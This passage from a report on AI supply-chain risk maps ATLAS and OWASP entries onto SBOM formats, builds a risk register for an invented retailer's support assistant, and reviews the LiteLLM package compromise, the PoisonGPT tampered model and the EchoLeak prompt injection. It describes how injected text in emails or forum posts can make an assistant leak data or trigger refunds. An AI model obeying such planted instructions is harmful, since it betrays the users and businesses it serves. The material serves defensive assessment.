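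The ten marks above would also benefit from having two engineers apply the rule separately to the G7 text and the OWASP list, then publish where they disagreed. They would probably disagree most often about data flow, since its usefulness depends on how much detail each engineer expects from the supplier.

### Which joins software can make

A program can follow a link between documents when both use the same identifier or somebody has already written down the match.

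| Join | Identifier | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Library to known vulnerability | Package URL | Decide whether the flaw matters here |
| Vulnerability to type of weakness | CWE number in the CVE record | Usually nothing |
| Downloaded model to the maker's model | File hash | Find a trustworthy source for the expected hash |
| ATLAS technique to ATT&CK technique | The reference in the ATLAS file | Choose a match where there is no reference |
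| OWASP entry to ATLAS or CWE | Entry code and edition | Make and review the table |
| G7 element to a CycloneDX or SPDX field | Element identifier | Check the close matches |
| Component to the attacks that matter for it | None | Judge from the system's design |

Even an automatic chain of lookups can miss the relevant entry. Suppose a scanner finds a CVE for the serving library and looks up its CWE number in OWASP's mapping. The CWE number identifies the type of programming mistake, but OWASP's supply-chain entry covers outdated packages whatever mistake they contain, so the lookup may not lead there.

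The last row of the table is the hardest to automate. A program could attach AML.T0010.003 to every model from outside the company, but the retailer's base model and search model would then get identical warnings. Only somebody who knows that the base model can trigger refunds would give its warning priority.

CycloneDX and SPDX both have a place for the result of that judgement. Each has a type of external reference for threat models, which are documents that describe how someone might attack a system and what would stop them. In CycloneDX, the retailer could add this to the base model's `externalReferences`:

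```json
{
  "type": "threat-model",
  "url": "security/base-7b-threats.md",
  "comment": "ATLAS 2026.07: AML.T0010.003; OWASP LLM 2026: LLM04, LLM05"
}
```

The `type` line gives the document type, `url` gives its location, and `comment` lists the relevant entries with their editions. A program can reliably find the threat model, but `comment` is free text, so the retailer and its partners would have to agree on a wording before their software could search for the codes. SPDX also has a reference type for CWE, but neither format has a dedicated field for ATLAS or OWASP identifiers.

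### Old numbers in new tables

Renumbering can cause a program to match a code to the wrong entry without reporting an error. The main OWASP field in AWS's format takes values from LLM01 to LLM10 with no year, and its documentation refers to the 2025 list. If the retailer used the format to record that its refund tool has too many permissions, it would enter LLM06, the 2025 code for Excessive Agency. A program that looked up LLM06 in a 2026 crosswalk would find Unbounded Consumption and might recommend a limit on computing costs. It wouldn't detect the mismatch because LLM06 is valid in both editions.

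Respan warns of the same problem with old security questionnaires. Cyber Security News's article on the 2026 list still gives Unbounded Consumption its old code, LLM10.

Crosswalks also go out of date in other ways. The description of version 2.0.0 of the software package for OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* lists three source lists and 17 frameworks, compared with four source lists and 25 frameworks in September. A company still using that version would have fewer mappings and might not notice. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's site still cites the final draft of that standard instead of the published version. By contrast, NIST's list marks a crosswalk to a draft of ISO/IEC 23894 as superseded and includes a revised one from August 2025.

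The machine-readable G7 edition defines the author's signature as `sbom-author-signature`, but the part of the same file that marks elements as requirements uses `sbom-integrity`, which is not defined. A program that collected the requirements by name would omit the signature. The same part also marks metadata elements as requirements, although the G7 agencies say their list is not mandatory.

The retailer could easily prevent much of this by including the year in each code in its risk file, as in the *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, which uses LLM01:2025 instead of LLM01. It could then convert old codes with a short table, since each 2025 entry has one successor. The table would not show changes in meaning, though. Hidden Context Exposure covers more than System Prompt Leakage did, so an engineer would have to read both entries to find out whether a test that the assistant passed under the old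 one is enough for the new one.

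## One system and three incidents assessed with the documents

Once the retailer has recorded codes and editions in its risk file, it can assess the assistant as a whole. Its engineers list the parts, trace the data, select the relevant attacks and check the application risks. They then judge likelihood and harm, choose controls and write down what they still don't know. The retailer's details are invented.

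### Parts and data flows

The parts come from the `components` and `services` lists in the retailer's CycloneDX file: the base model, the adapter, the search model, the document index, the serving library with all its dependencies, the refund tool and the payment company's service. These lists describe only the finished assistant, so the engineers also read `formulation`, where they recorded the software that trained the adapter and converted the base model. That software runs on machines that hold passwords and keys, though never on the live server.

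For the data flows, the engineers start from the G7's system data flow element and add a column showing who can write the content.

| Flow | Who can write the content | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Forum threads and manuals → index → model | Anyone with a forum account; manufacturers | Answers and refunds |
| Chat message → model | Anyone | Answers and refunds |
| Support tickets → adapter | Past customers and staff | Every later answer |
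| Model → chat page | Whoever influenced the model | The customer's browser |
| Model → refund tool → payment service | Whoever influenced the model | The retailer's money |

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, warns about systems that combine private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. The assistant reads text from strangers. Its adapter may have memorised private details from the tickets, and the chat page could send data out if it automatically loads images from addresses in the model's answers. An attacker who only wants a refund doesn't need private data, because the refund tool can send them money.

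### Attacks and application risks

The engineers next work through the tactics in ATLAS release 2026.07, keeping a technique only if they can point to the part or flow it would use. If they filtered for generative and agentic systems, they would miss some records that MITRE labels only "Enterprise", including the one on searching technical databases for details of a victim's AI.

They keep AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) for the models and software, Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) for the tickets, indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) for the forum threads, and AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) for the refund tool. They also keep Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019), which covers attackers who release a poisoned dataset, either a new one or a variant of an existing one. The base model's maker might have trained on such a dataset, but the retailer has no way to check.

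The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 adds risks that involve no attacker. The engineers record the invented returns policy under Misinformation (LLM07), a risk they would not have found in ATLAS. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) and Improper Output Handling (LLM10) lead them to examine the chat page. They leave Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) out of the register because a spending limit for each customer deals with it easily.

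### Likelihood, harm and controls

None of these documents gives a likelihood, and ATLAS's maturity ratings don't substitute for one. This applies even to Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058), which has the highest rating according to PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models*, an entry in an unofficial copy of the catalogue. The engineers therefore define three terms. "Likely" means they expect the event within a year, "possible" means they expect it within about five years, and "unlikely" means they don't expect it during the assistant's lifetime but can't rule it out.

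Harm is easier to estimate because the engineers know the limits. The refund tool pays out at most £500 a day, and somebody reviews the totals every Monday, so an attacker working through the model could take at most 7 × £500 = £3,500 before the review.

That limit exists only in the retailer's program. A thief who copied the payment company's key from a server could call the payment service directly and ignore the limit. The engineers noticed this while tracing the last flow in the table and asked the payment company to enforce a daily limit as well.

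The controls come from several documents. NIST SP 800-218A recommends verifying acquired models, and ETSI EN 304 223 and OWASP's Excessive Agency entry (LLM03) support narrow permissions. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, recommends using lock files, which fix the exact version and hash of every package, and waiting for a period before installing new releases. In the last column of the register, the engineers mark gaps explicitly, following CISA's practice.

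| Risk | ATLAS and OWASP 2026 entries | Likelihood | Harm | Main controls | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked software package steals the payment key | AML.T0010; LLM04 | Possible | Refunds up to the payment company's limit, and other stolen secrets | Lock file; three-day wait; limit at the payment company | What past build jobs installed |
| The base model has a backdoor | AML.T0010.003; LLM04, LLM05 | Unlikely | Up to £3,500 | Hash from the maker's own site; refund limits | The base model's training data |
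| Planted tickets mislead the adapter | AML.T0020; LLM05 | Unlikely | Up to £3,500 | Search for near-identical complaints; keep every training set | Whether old tickets include any |
| A forum thread triggers refunds | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053; LLM01, LLM03 | Likely | Up to £3,500 | Check against orders; no refunds while forum text is in the input | How often the model obeys such text |
| The model invents a returns policy | LLM07 | Likely | Small sums, often | Refund tool applies the written policy | The error rate |
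| An answer reveals another customer's details | LLM02, LLM10 | Possible | Legal claims and lost trust | Remove personal details before training; chat page loads nothing from outside | What the adapter memorised |

The top three rows concern acquired parts, and the rest concern the running assistant. The engineers put the stolen payment key first because it could cost this retailer the most, although OWASP ranks supply chain fourth.

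No document supplied the likelihoods or the sums of money. The documents also cannot establish whether forum threads improve the answers enough to justify the risk, or who at the retailer may accept any remaining risk. Another team could reasonably rate the planted tickets "possible", since any customer can write one.

### A hijacked package: LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a single way to call models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process and without changing the source code on GitHub. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the maintainers ran in their build process. They believe that an earlier attack on Trivy gave the attacker access to their publishing credentials.

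The packages searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program imported it, but installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's maintainers give about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts over 119,000 downloads. It also estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, so the longer period fits the download count better. A company checking its exposure should use the widest window anyone gives. The maintainers tell users to check installations made up to 16:00 UTC.

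An engineer who had read ATLAS would have known about the general danger, because AML.T0010 covers software that the victim acquires. *Case Study*, a set of training notes by r33n3 (2026), places the attack under ATT&CK's T1195.002, compromise of the software supply chain. OWASP's supply-chain entry might even have encouraged the wrong habit, updating promptly, because its 2025 text lists outdated packages first. On 24 March the newest version was the dangerous one, and companies that had put off updating were safe.

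A bill of materials made the day before would have listed a safe version of LiteLLM. It probably wouldn't have shown whether the next build would fetch the newest version automatically, which was the weakness that mattered. None of CISA's 17 fields records this, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically.

An inventory would have been more useful once the warnings came out. On 25 March, Schaumann (2026) circulated advisory PYSEC-2026-2 in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. A company with a complete record could have searched it for the two versions within minutes. The record would have had to cover every level of dependency, because LiteLLM's maintainers warn that agent frameworks and similar tools may have installed the package without the user asking for it. An SBOM with only top-level dependencies, which the Cyber Resilience Act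 accepts, could have missed LiteLLM.

Even a complete SBOM of the finished product might omit a package that an automated build job installed for a few minutes. The maintainers published two scripts that search build logs for such cases. A VEX statement could also have misled people if a supplier had chosen "not affected" because its code never calls the package, since version 1.82.8 took effect without being called.

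Datadog Security Labs advised treating all credentials on any machine that had installed the package as exposed. After finding the package, responders also had to look for ways the attacker might have kept access, for outbound traffic, and for activity in Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run their servers. A bill of materials doesn't normally list the credentials on each machine, so the retailer would need a separate list to know which ones to replace.

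LiteLLM's maintainers report that users of their official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and its dependencies, were unaffected because the image fixes the version of each dependency. It is safe to infer that a waiting period would also have protected users, because PyPI quarantined the packages within hours and a computer set to ignore anything less than three days old would not have installed them. However, waiting delays security fixes unless the company exempts them, as some update tools do by default.

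PyPI also recommends Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and LiteLLM has since adopted it. It is harder to know whether this would have stopped the attack, because a stolen credential would soon have expired, but malicious code running in the release process might have been able to request a new one.

### A tampered model under a borrowed name: PoisonGPT, 2023

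PoisonGPT was a demonstration by Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool to prove where models come from. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they used a published editing method to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI. The altered model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

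PromptRiskDB dates the case to July 2023 and, like the official catalogue it copies, describes what could have happened to users. There are no known victims. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research.

Huynh and Hardouin argue that ordinary tests would hardly detect such a change. Their evidence is that the original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen. But ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, so nobody would expect a false claim about the moon to affect the score. A history quiz might have caught the change if it included a question about that claim. Their broader point holds, since a tester can't ask about every fact.

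PoisonGPT was one of several incidents from 2023 on which MITRE based new ATLAS tactics and techniques, so it would be hindsight to say that today's ATLAS would have warned people. MITRE now describes the attack under *Publish Poisoned Models*, which covers both new models and poisoned variants of existing ones. The G7 elements and SPDX's AI fields also came after PoisonGPT.

Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that uses the model for a history chatbot. If that school kept an AI bill of materials today, the package URL in it would contain the misspelled account name. A person could easily overlook the missing letter, but a program that checks the name against a list of approved accounts would flag it. The school could also compare the hash of the weights file with that of EleutherAI's own file, and the two would differ.

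The record would have helped somewhat with the response. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted the model was malicious, and a school with the package URL on file could have recognised its own copy from the news. A scanner would probably not have flagged the model, since PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* lists no CVE for the case.

The school could have prevented the harm by checking the account against an approved list, or the model against a hash from EleutherAI's own page, before using the model. PromptRiskDB lists ATLAS's mitigation Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014), which recommends checking signatures, but the owner of the "EleuterAI" account could also have signed the model.

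Public hubs have improved their defenses since then, but mostly against other attacks. Hugging Face has added more outside scanners, but they wouldn't detect a changed fact in the weights, and publishers still don't have to sign their models. Even in 2023, only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to its real account, but that didn't stop others from imitating its name. A later ATLAS case on PromptRiskDB, "Organization Confusion on Hugging Face" (AML.CS0027), also involves a misleading account. The researcher in that case showed that an editing tool could put false facts into a Llama 2 model.

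### A prompt injection in a deployed assistant: EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by sending an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would then contact the address automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

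In the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains that anything in the model's context could have leaked, including chat history and retrieved files. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June.

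Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The known leaks therefore come from the researchers' own tests, though outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement.

The catalogues had covered this kind of attack well before 2025. The 2023 incidents that MITRE used for new ATLAS entries included a leak from ChatGPT, in which hostile websites reached the model through plug-ins and took the conversation history. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak from a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT case, or with Willison's remark that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. The newer element in EchoLeak was that the victim didn't have to click anything.

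Microsoft also knew about the danger already, so another general warning about prompt injection would have added little. The company had installed a filter for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers and restricted where the browser could load images from, but the researchers got past all three defences.

Ravia therefore wants more specific categories, and proposes "LLM Scope Violation" for when untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares this with stack overflows, a type of memory error. Engineers developed a specific defence against them after distinguishing them from buffer overflows in general. The comparison is reasonable, but naming a category doesn't guarantee that a defence will follow, and Aim, which named this one, sells protection against it.

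If Microsoft had given customers a full bill of materials with the G7 elements, a careful data flow entry would have shown that outside emails and internal files reached the same model, and that its answers went to a browser. A customer could have recognised Willison's dangerous combination from this. But the entry would probably have left out the permitted Microsoft service that the researchers used to get data past the browser's restrictions, a path that is easier to see now that they have published it.

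The inventory would have helped very little with the response. The CVE record (GCVE, 2025) lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, with a dash in place of a version number. Customers had no version to look up and no update to install. A company could tell it had been at risk just from knowing that it used Copilot, which it surely knew already.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports two public severity scores for the vulnerability, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable one and alter some data, while the database's analysts did not.

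The weakness class changed as well. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, still listed CWE-77, command injection, but GCVE now shows the broader CWE-74. A company that had used the CWE number to match the flaw to its controls would have had to repeat the matching.

Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack, so it was up to Microsoft to apply effective controls. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot not use outside emails when answering questions about internal matters unless the user asks for them. This would have blocked the attack at an early stage, but also made Copilot less useful to anyone whose work depends on emails from clients. They also suggest tighter limits on what the browser may load.

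Their table of which defence stops which step is best read as informed opinion, because they state that they ran no experiments and worked only from public information. The table nonetheless looks like a set of test results, and one sentence refers to "our tests".

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw also from 2025, shows why browser limits alone aren't enough. A hostile email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool collect data from a user's inbox and send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the user's browser or the user's company's monitoring. In October 2025, stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) listed another Microsoft flaw, CVE-2025-59252, with a description almost identical to EchoLeak's.

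The retailer runs its own assistant, unlike Copilot's customers, so it can restrict both routes. It can stop the chat page from loading outside images and allow the server to contact only the payment company and the few other services it needs.
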